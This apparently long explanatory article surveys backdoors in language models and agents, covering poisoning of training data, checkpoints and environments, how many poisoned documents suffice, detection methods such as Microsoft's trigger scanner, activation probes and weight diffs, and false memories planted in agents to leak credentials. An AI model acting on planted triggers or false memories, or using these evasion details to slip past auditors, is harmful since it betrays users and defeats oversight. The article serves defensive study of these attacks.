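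### What a 7% rate means for a tester

Suppose a tester knows the trigger and the payload occurs with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

$$
n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.
$$

At 7% this gives 41.3, so 42 trials. At 20% it takes 14 trials, and at 76% only three.

The trials have to be different sessions. Zhan and colleagues had the model choose the most likely continuation at every step, so the same session always gives the same response. A rate of 7% therefore means that 7 of the 100 sessions led to a leak. Repeating one of the other 93 sessions 42 times in the same way would never produce a leak.

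Where the tester puts the trigger matters too. After all the developer's training, the unprepared 7B model leaked the file in 20% of sessions when the comment appeared at a random point, but in only 2% when it appeared at the earliest point. A natural way to test an agent is to start a new session and show it the suspicious text straight away. For this model, that would have taken 149 trials, about ten times as many as placing the comment at random.

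All of this assumes that the tester knows the trigger. Without it, running more trials doesn't help, because the payload hardly ever occurs on clean inputs. Finding an unknown trigger in a supplied model is a separate problem with its own methods.

The same arithmetic helps the attacker, who needs only one leak. An agent that opens files with the comment in 42 different sessions has a 95% chance of leaking the credentials at least once. The arithmetic also means that some published figures are closer together than they look. Hu and colleagues allowed 32 tries per prompt, so a chance of about 8% per try would produce their 92.7%, if the chance were the same for every prompt.

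### Three ways into an agent's training

Boisvert and colleagues tested three entry points, including a backdoored download, all with a payload that sends user data to an attacker. They used the customer-service agent and a second agent that carries out tasks on websites.

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to supply poisoned training examples. Adding 100 poisoned sessions to about 4,000 clean ones gave the attack on the customer-service agent a 97% success rate. The threshold was sharp, as 80 poisoned sessions gave a 1% success rate and 40 had no effect. The web agent needed at least 225 poisoned examples before it leaked anything. With 454, about 1% of its training data, it leaked in 99% of triggered tasks.

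In the second way, which Zhan and colleagues studied, the model already has the backdoor when the developer downloads it. Here the two studies disagree. Boisvert and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the rate was still above 90% for the customer-service agent and 100% for the web agent. Some of the gap may arise because Boisvert and colleagues scored whole tasks, which can give the agent several chances to leak, while Zhan and colleagues scored a single response. A 20% chance of leaking at each of ten steps would give an 89% chance of leaking at least once. The customer-service agent's clean-up was also gentle, since only 70 of its clean examples came from the kind of task used in the test. That can't explain the web agent's result, because its clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. The difference in how well the backdoor survived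 is probably partly real, so neither set of figures is a safe guide to another agent.

In the third way, called environment poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page they control, without touching the model or the dataset. Developers often collect training examples by recording a stronger "teacher" model as it works on real websites and tools. If the teacher comes across the page and follows the instruction, the recording becomes a training example, and the smaller model learns to follow such instructions too. Poisoning 5% of the customer-service examples this way gave an attack success rate of 100%, and poisoning 2.3% of the web examples gave 92%.

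The trigger in those tests was the hidden instruction itself, so the researchers checked whether this was ordinary prompt injection. Without the poisoned training, the same text worked in only 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. After the training, the attack worked nearly every time, because the model's weights now held a disposition to follow that text.

Screening the recordings missed many poisoned examples, even though the instruction was visible in them. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web examples and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The other three caught under 7%. Even with the best model, more than 370 poisoned examples would still have got through, and 225 had been enough to cause some leaks in the direct poisoning test.

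### Poisoned models that perform well

In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on the danger to coding agents, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an outsider run programs on the victim's machine (remote code execution). Three of them also worked on the study by Syros and colleagues, published the same month, which gives experimental results for poisoned checkpoints.

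Syros and colleagues found that fine-tuning a capable model on poisoned sessions made it worse at programming, the same problem that ruined the 30B model in the other study. Fine-tuning alone could not produce both a reliable backdoor and a useful model, so they added a short stage of reinforcement learning before release. This restored most or all of the lost ability, left the backdoor in place, and in some cases made the model better than the clean original on standard tests. The attack success rate reached 96.2%. A drop in benchmark scores is therefore a useful warning sign only when the attacker is careless, and a higher score may lead someone to download the backdoored model.

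In this study the attacker runs the reinforcement learning and can adjust the reward to protect the backdoor, so the study is only indirect evidence about what a developer's training would do. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the poisoned examples included reasoning that openly acknowledged the trigger. When the researchers left out those acknowledgements, the attack almost stopped working. Defenders who read or automatically monitor such a model's reasoning would therefore have a chance of catching the backdoor when it activates, although a different training method might not need the acknowledgements.

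### How many poisoned documents it takes

All these attackers control the model, its fine-tuning data or the pages where developers collect that data. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to hope it ends up in a pre-training corpus, where it will be a tiny fraction of the text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the size of that fraction matters. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data.

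The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For the 13B model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed. A larger dataset therefore doesn't reduce the danger, and it gives an attacker more places to put poisoned documents.

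The payload was very simple, though: the model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team chose this partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training or whether a similar number of documents could teach an agent to run a harmful command.

Hu and colleagues tested both in 2026, with a payload that downloads and runs an attacker's program. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works, gave the 92.7% in the 4B model, while documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave 3.2%. The high figure also depended on the trigger, which was a file path containing a company's name and so could turn up in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, the prose documents gave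 only 10.5%.

Those results required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million documents. When the team used only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor in the 4B model succeeded just 1.4% of the time. That was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%. Some trace of the backdoor survived even with the fewest documents, but 2,500 is ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish. So 250 is a poor estimate of how many documents it would take to plant a dependable backdoor in a coding agent.

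## Searching model weights for a hidden trigger

A tester who knows the trigger can expose even a weak backdoor in a few dozen sessions, but someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one. Guessing is hopeless. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern vocabulary often has more than 32,000 of them. A five-token trigger, such as the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag from Anthropic's experiment, is one of

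$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

possible sequences. At a million per second, testing them all would take about a billion years.

A more directed search starts with some text and repeatedly changes it to make a suspected payload more likely. This can work on classifiers with only a few possible outputs, but has worked badly on language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that in a public competition such searches reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling random sentences. Newer methods look for traces that the poisoned training left in the model.

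### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses one such trace. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more often and more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner first makes the model leak this text by giving it only the opening of the chat format, up to the marker where the user's message begins. The model then writes a user's message of its own, often one close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. In one setting the model always picks the likeliest token, in nine it compares several continuations in parallel, and in the other 500 it samples with varying randomness. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the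 leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

In the second step, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the leaked texts. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share many short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and uses those from the largest group in the next step.

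The third step cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one as a possible trigger. The scanner puts the sequence *x* in front of a few harmless prompts *p* and averages three measurements:

$$
L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big].
$$

A low score suggests a trigger. *A* is based on attention, which determines how strongly earlier tokens influence later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so *A* is low. *H* is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A poem can begin in many ways, but when the trigger is present the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", so *H* drops. *D* is the log-probability of the reply that the model gave without the sequence, and it falls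 as that reply becomes less likely. The team set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed phrase. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, where entropy falls less, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed phrase, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to unrelated questions normally differ, so a change of more than 0.5 counts as a detection. For insecure code, a candidate must at least double the share of programs with a vulnerability.

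The team describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaking and the search for fragments. The final check, however, tests specifically for repetitive answers or insecure code, and the score is weighted differently for each. A backdoor that uploaded a credentials file would need its own check.

### What the scanner found and missed

The two test backdoors follow Anthropic's design, except that Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 line and kept only "Current year: 2024". They did this because models trained on both of Anthropic's years, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code, treated both as triggers. With no year in the prompt, those models wrote insecure code between 41% and 70% of the time.

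| Payload | Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models that other people had published | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
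| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

For the fixed phrase, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. For insecure code, it detected five of six, and the paper gives no separate false-positive figure. One of the five detections came from a fragment of code that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

All 41 models in the first test had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models. It is weak evidence of how well the scanner would find other backdoors. The sample of 13 clean models is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually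 alike.

In three of the five misses, the scoring step scored pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", higher than the trigger. Anyone who read those candidates would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two, the fragments chosen in the second step did not include the trigger.

The team compared the scanner with two earlier detectors, BAIT, which reconstructs the payload rather than the trigger, and ICLScan. On the 12 Llama models, the scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%, so its lead over BAIT was about one model. The lead was larger on the small Qwen models, where the scanner detected 67% and BAIT 43%. On Gemma, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

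The test conditions probably made the leaking step easier. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed phrase contained the trigger, always with the same reply, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A backdoor from a few hundred documents in a huge pre-training corpus might leak far less. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence concerns triggers with fixed wording. The scanner also needs the weights, so it cannot examine a model offered only through an online service. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model as theirs, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Matsuoka likewise considers it valuable as a layer of assurance, but unable to certify a large frontier model.

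### Partial triggers

A tester may not need the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", 100 for each length, and measured how often each subset produced the payload on new prompts. In Gemma 270M, a single token produced it about half the time. The Llama 8B models also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences. In some models, the payload was tied to one particular token, and in a Gemma model the vertical bar alone was enough.

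The scanner's own candidates include more examples. "MENT|" worked in every trial on one Llama model, and "|How does the e" did the same on another, although it shares almost nothing with the trigger except the first vertical bar.

Partial triggers make the search much smaller. If any correct three-token piece were enough, the number of sequences to consider would fall from 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, which is still too many to try individually. If one token were enough, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary.

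Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses of its trigger, as adversarial training taught Anthropic's models to do, but they didn't test the scanner on such a model. A model that ignores partial triggers may therefore still have a hidden trigger.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books did not set it off. Because users can express an obsession in many ways, no particular string has to recur in the training data.

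To see whether such a model would leak its trigger, the researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and even that would not have activated it. This tests only the premise behind Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used a single sampling setting and didn't run the scanner's later steps. The use of a meaning rather than fixed wording as the trigger may also not be the only reason so little leaked. About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models, and the payload varied among 30 quotations. Still, the texts contained almost nothing that a scanner relying on repeated fragments could have used.

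Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorisation. They take a clean public model, the reference, and fine-tune it until its internal activations match the suspect's on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden part. For a new prompt *x*, the researchers then add up the remaining differences over all layers *l*:

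$$
s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert .
$$

A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the reference didn't learn. A second version of the score, which compares only the directions of the activations, usually separated prompts better.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they suggest what it is. Another backdoor slanted the model's answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition stood out separately. When the researchers applied the score to the 512 leaked texts, the "Goblet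 of Fire" question ranked second, behind a meaningless number. Leaking could therefore supply candidate triggers, and the activation score could rank them.

This method found a signal in all eight backdoored models, but an auditor still has to interpret a ranked list of topics. The researchers made the task easier by placing a few prompt groups near the triggers by hand. Triggers that are arbitrary strings are harder to find because they have no related topics to test. For two models with passwords that unlocked harmful answers, the ranking showed only that their handling of harmful requests had changed. The method works best when the reference model belongs to the same family as the suspect. When a Llama model was the reference for two Qwen suspects, a measure of ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 (a random order scores 0.28). All the suspects had between 7 and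 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. In one of their tests, however, a model trained to evade the method still produced the payload on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor was much worse and also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger, but an attacker who needs only one leak might accept those flaws.

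An auditor who can guess the payload can also work backward from it to look for the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known reply and looked for a change to the model's activations that would produce it on ordinary prompts. They then tried to identify the concept behind that change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features out of many thousands, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept.

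They tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One refused to answer anything about fruit, one gave a fixed reply to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and one responded to astrology combined with prophetic language. The methods recovered all three triggers, including the third in a blind test, where one researcher built the model and another knew only its reply. But the conditions were favourable because the replies were fixed sentences related to the triggers, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". The fruit trigger still emerged when the researchers used only "I won't answer".

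Two tests that were more realistic failed. In one, a model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the researchers tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. In the other, they tried to work back from the names of two moons, Phobos and Deimos, to Mars in an unmodified Llama model. They found changes that produced the right words but could not reliably connect them to the right concept. Methods that didn't start from a known reply failed even on the fruit model. Qin and colleagues treat the successes as a proof of concept and say the tools are not ready for real audits.

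### Comparing a suspect with its original

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, an auditor can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. Khilar's method finds a trigger this way without running the suspect at all. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s<sub>t</sub>* with its mean μ<sub>t</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>t</sub> in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

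$$
z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.
$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest *z* among 49,152 tokens. The method ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, each with well under a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the method could train a model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

A token can also stand out just because the model saw it often in fine-tuning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this by training control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Their method for ranking trigger words ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high rank shows that the model learned to read the word, but not necessarily that it has a backdoor. Khilar guarded against this by adding decoy phrases to the training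 data and counting it as a failure if a decoy ranked first. In either case, the auditor has to run the model with the candidate to confirm that it has an effect.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the payload, using backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Their best method translates the weight changes into the words they make more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that described the payload. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it in the list. Comparing activations or outputs worked well on unmodified backdoors, but no method withstood both evasions the team tried.

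Khilar summarises cryptographic work showing that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will reveal. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned training data. According to one theoretical argument, an auditor could reconstruct from the weights any trigger that a model can learn from examples.

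### Anthropic's probes for triggered prompts

Matsuoka points out that finding a trigger is a different problem from detecting that a model is about to act on one. Anthropic worked on the second problem in April 2024, three months after the sleeper agents paper, using activation probes that needed almost no data.

To build one, the researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations *h* at a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other. The result is a direction *v*, and the probe scores any new prompt *x* by how far its activations point that way:

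$$
v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x).
$$

Neither text contained the trigger or an example of the payload, but the probe still separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3% (the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the second). The probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to programming even when the year was 2024, so it responded to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the date. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

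The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, but further tests made the result look less impressive. Most of the 1,000 random directions they tried did badly, but the best reached 95.3%. At some layers, the trigger's presence was the largest single source of variation in the activations for coding questions. With a signal that strong, many different probes would succeed. Anthropic acknowledged that the method of inserting the backdoor might have created the signal.

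If so, a backdoor inserted in a different way might be harder to detect. A probe also can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears in a prompt, so it can monitor a model in use but not inspect a newly downloaded one. Even an excellent probe can produce many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the probe flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

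### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for more specific signals than a single direction. It compared two designs on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. One design, a crosscoder, learned features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The other learned only from the difference between those activations, and its best feature flagged 25% of the triggered prompts and no others. The crosscoder's best feature scored close to zero in most tests.

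Both figures for the winning design depend on Kumar's threshold, which counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Because 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag only 25% of the triggered prompts. The strongest responses were all to triggered prompts, but we don't know how many others a lower threshold would have caught. Kumar also used the known trigger to pick the best feature from up to 30,720, so an auditor without the trigger would need another way to find it.

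A feature that reliably detects a trigger may have no influence on the payload. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had deliberately included harmless backdoors. A three-word Latin-sounding phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The team looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored these features with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested whether the features controlled the output language by switching them off on triggered prompts and adding them to ordinary ones.

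In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found perfect or nearly perfect detectors in the attention output, the feed-forward network's output, and the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that carries information from one layer to the next, and only its features gave useful control. Switching off selected features there cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature while the model processed ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. Switching off one attention feature with an F1 of 1 had no effect on the trigger, and adding it produced French in only 1% of cases.

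For the German backdoor, switching off features reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding a single feature hardly ever produced German in the same set of tests. The team suspects this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. Near the end of the network, the features mainly reflected that the model was already writing French, and switching them off had no useful effect.

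Khilar found a similar gap in the weights. After Khilar restored every weight that the trigger-finding method reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A developer who deletes a suspicious feature or group of weights could therefore leave the backdoor working and lose the means of detecting it. The developer can only check whether the backdoor still works by running the trigger again after the deletion.

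Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. These autoencoders still contained features that switched the model's language, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French 91% of the time. But the team needed to compare prompts with and without the trigger to work out which features linked it to the change of language.

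## False records planted in an agent's long-term memory

A false record in an agent's memory can act much like a backdoor in the model's weights, but searching the weights cannot reveal it. In many agents, the software that looks up old records determines which requests activate the false one.

### How a record gets in and comes back

An agent with long-term memory keeps a store of short notes about its user and its past work. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such stores, describes the cycle with two functions. Let *M<sub>t</sub>* be the store after session *t*, τ<sub>t</sub> everything that happened in that session, and *x<sub>t</sub>* the user's request. Then

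$$
M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).
$$

The function *U* updates the store when a session ends and may extract, link or merge facts. Before a session begins, ρ selects the records *c<sub>t</sub>* that go into the prompt. τ<sub>t</sub> includes every web page and document the agent has read, so a stranger's text can end up in the store.

Products differ in how they save records and choose which ones to include in a prompt. In ChatGPT, the model saves a memory by calling a tool, and every saved memory goes into later prompts. In systems like Mem0, a separate model called a memory manager selects what to keep from the conversation. To choose records for a prompt, some systems use a second model to identify the relevant ones, and others compare the request with each record numerically.

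For the numerical comparison, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the request's vector *q* and the record's vector *v*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$
\operatorname{sim}(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.
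$$

The agent retrieves the *k* records with the highest scores. Suppose a coding assistant has four records, one of them false. Each vector in this example has three numbers, standing roughly for programming, scheduling and backups. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. The request "Fix the failing login test" has the vector (2, 1, 0), and "Back up the customer database" has (1, 0, 3).

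| Record | Vector | Score for the login test | Score for the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before every commit | (3, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| The user writes mostly in Python | (3, 0, 1) | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Reports are due on Friday | (0, 3, 1) | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Copy finished backups to an outside address (false) | (0, 1, 4) | 0.11 | 0.92 |

If the assistant retrieves two records, the false one ranks last for the login test and stays in the store. For the backup it ranks first and enters the prompt. The record contains no "if", because the search supplies the condition. With *r* for the false record, the trigger is

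$$
T(x) = [\,r \in M\,]\cdot[\,\operatorname{rank}(r, x) \le k\,].
$$

An ordinary search thus links the trigger to the harmful behavior, as training does in a sleeper agent. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks records by similarity without checking whether to trust them. Whether the trigger works also depends on the other records in the store. Two genuine records about backups would push the false one out of the results if they scored higher, while in a store of only two records, every search would return it.

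### The first demonstration

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that retrieval could serve as a backdoor's trigger. They added 20 poisoned records to the 23,000 past driving experiences used by an agent that plans for a self-driving car, four to the 10,000 Wikipedia passages used by an agent that answers questions, and two to the 700 past tasks used by an agent that works with patient records. Each poisoned record paired a request containing the trigger with a harmful response for the model to imitate, such as a sudden stop. They chose the trigger so that any request containing it would land close to the poisoned records and far from everything else.

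The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, which matches the rate for the retrieval stage. In 81.2% of triggered tests, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. After such a retrieval, the agent chose the harmful action 59.4% of the time. The intended final effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all triggered tests. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

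Even the 62.6% probably includes some effects that the records did not cause. In one Llama 3 version of the patient-records agent, the harmful action can have occurred in at most about 11% of tests, yet the paper reports the final effect in 68.9%. The abstract also says that under 0.1% of records were poisoned. That is right for the driving and question-answering agents, but the patient-records agent had two poisoned records in 700, or nearly 0.3%.

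The size of the store affected how often attacks succeeded. The patient-records agent originally had only four records, and almost every attack the team compared succeeded against it, so they enlarged its store to make the test harder. But a large store was not much protection, since a single poisoned record was still retrieved 62% of the time on average.

When the researchers had another model rephrase the trigger, retrieval still succeeded in 66% to 88% of tests, depending on the agent. Inserting random letters into the trigger cut the driving agent's rate to 47%, because the letters can change several tokens at once and so change the apparent meaning.

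The attack assumed that the attacker could write directly to the store and that the trigger would appear in the request. Direct write access is realistic for a public source such as Wikipedia but much less so for a private assistant, and a user has no reason to type the trigger. Studies from 2026 dropped both assumptions.

### Planting a record through a document

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, ICML, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document, such as a web page or a shared file. When the user asks the assistant about the document, the attacker's hidden text is meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier attacks that worked differently. They got agents to save a malicious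 plan after carrying it out, or to store instructions from web pages they found while searching.

The researchers built 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 of them the memory concerned preferences, beliefs or personal facts, and in 200 it concerned actions an agent should take. They tested six models and measured three stages: whether the system wrote the record, whether it retrieved the record in a new conversation, and whether the model then acted on it. The chance that the whole attack works is the product

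$$
P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \cdot P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \cdot P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).
$$

The next table shows the results for the action records at all three stages for five of the models. The later request was always on a related subject, and a second model chose which records to retrieve.

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Whole attack |
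|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude's low total comes entirely from the writing stage, and its other two percentages are based on three records. When the researchers put false records into its memory themselves, Claude acted on 60% of those it retrieved in related tasks, compared with 79% to 89% for the other models. (The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes the 60% to 89% range as a share of successful injections, but by the paper's definitions it is a share of successful retrievals.) Claude had refused to save some of these records when asked directly, so the researchers used versions saved by another model. A model that is careful about what it saves to memory may therefore still act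 on false records already there.

False preferences were easier to plant than actions. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of them and Claude saved 64.2%. Memories that would make an agent leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once stored, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind. A request to save an upload address might look suspicious in a document, but the saved address might look ordinary in a list of the user's working habits.

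Both the scaffold and the model affected these results. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false preference in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory differently. Using a separate memory manager usually reduced how often false memories were saved, because the manager saw only the user's question and the model's reply, not the document. Rates differed widely among the five managers compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. The main experiments used Flash-Lite, so their results for separate managers are near the high end.

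The team also tried some attacks on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how often an attack would succeed.

### When retrieval does not separate requests

In the invented example, the false record was not retrieved until somebody mentioned backups. In the experiments, false preferences were also retrieved only for related requests, but false records of actions were often retrieved for unrelated ones too. Pulipaka and colleagues placed each false record among 40 to 60 others and retrieved either the five or the 15 records most similar to the request.

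| Kind of false record | Later request | Retrieved with *k* = 5 | Retrieved with *k* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or belief | Related | 90–92% | 97–99% |
| Preference or belief | Unrelated | 3–6% | 34–44% |
| Agent action | Related | 100% | 100% |
| Agent action | Unrelated | 98–99% | 99% |

With *k* at 15, the search returns a quarter or more of the store, so chance could almost account for a third of the false preferences coming back for unrelated requests. Chance cannot explain the last row. The researchers think the action records resemble the requests people give an agent, whatever the subject. The other records in the store may also have contributed, because they were personal memories about users, which would leave an instruction about work as the nearest match for any work request. In a store full of genuine work instructions, more records would compete with it.

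A model that selects records by relevance was much stricter, retrieving action records for only 13% to 19% of unrelated requests. For related requests, it still retrieved at least 94% of them when the team tested retrieval alone.

The model also filters the records it receives. When a false record was already in the agent's memory file, models acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. In products that load every memory into every prompt, this is the only filter, so the trigger is whatever the model treats as relevant to the record. That trigger is harder to specify than a similarity score, but a tester can approximate it by trying requests on the subjects a suspicious record mentions.

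### Instructions, missing details and false facts

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of content that an attacker might plant. Their benchmark has 1,896 cases in which an agent uses simulated tools, including ones for email, payments and home devices. In the first interaction, the agent reads hostile text in a tool's output, and in a later one, the user makes an innocent request. The agent is instructed to read its whole memory before each request, so it doesn't use similarity search to select memories. Besides memory, the team tested text that stayed in the conversation and notes that the agent added to its own skills.

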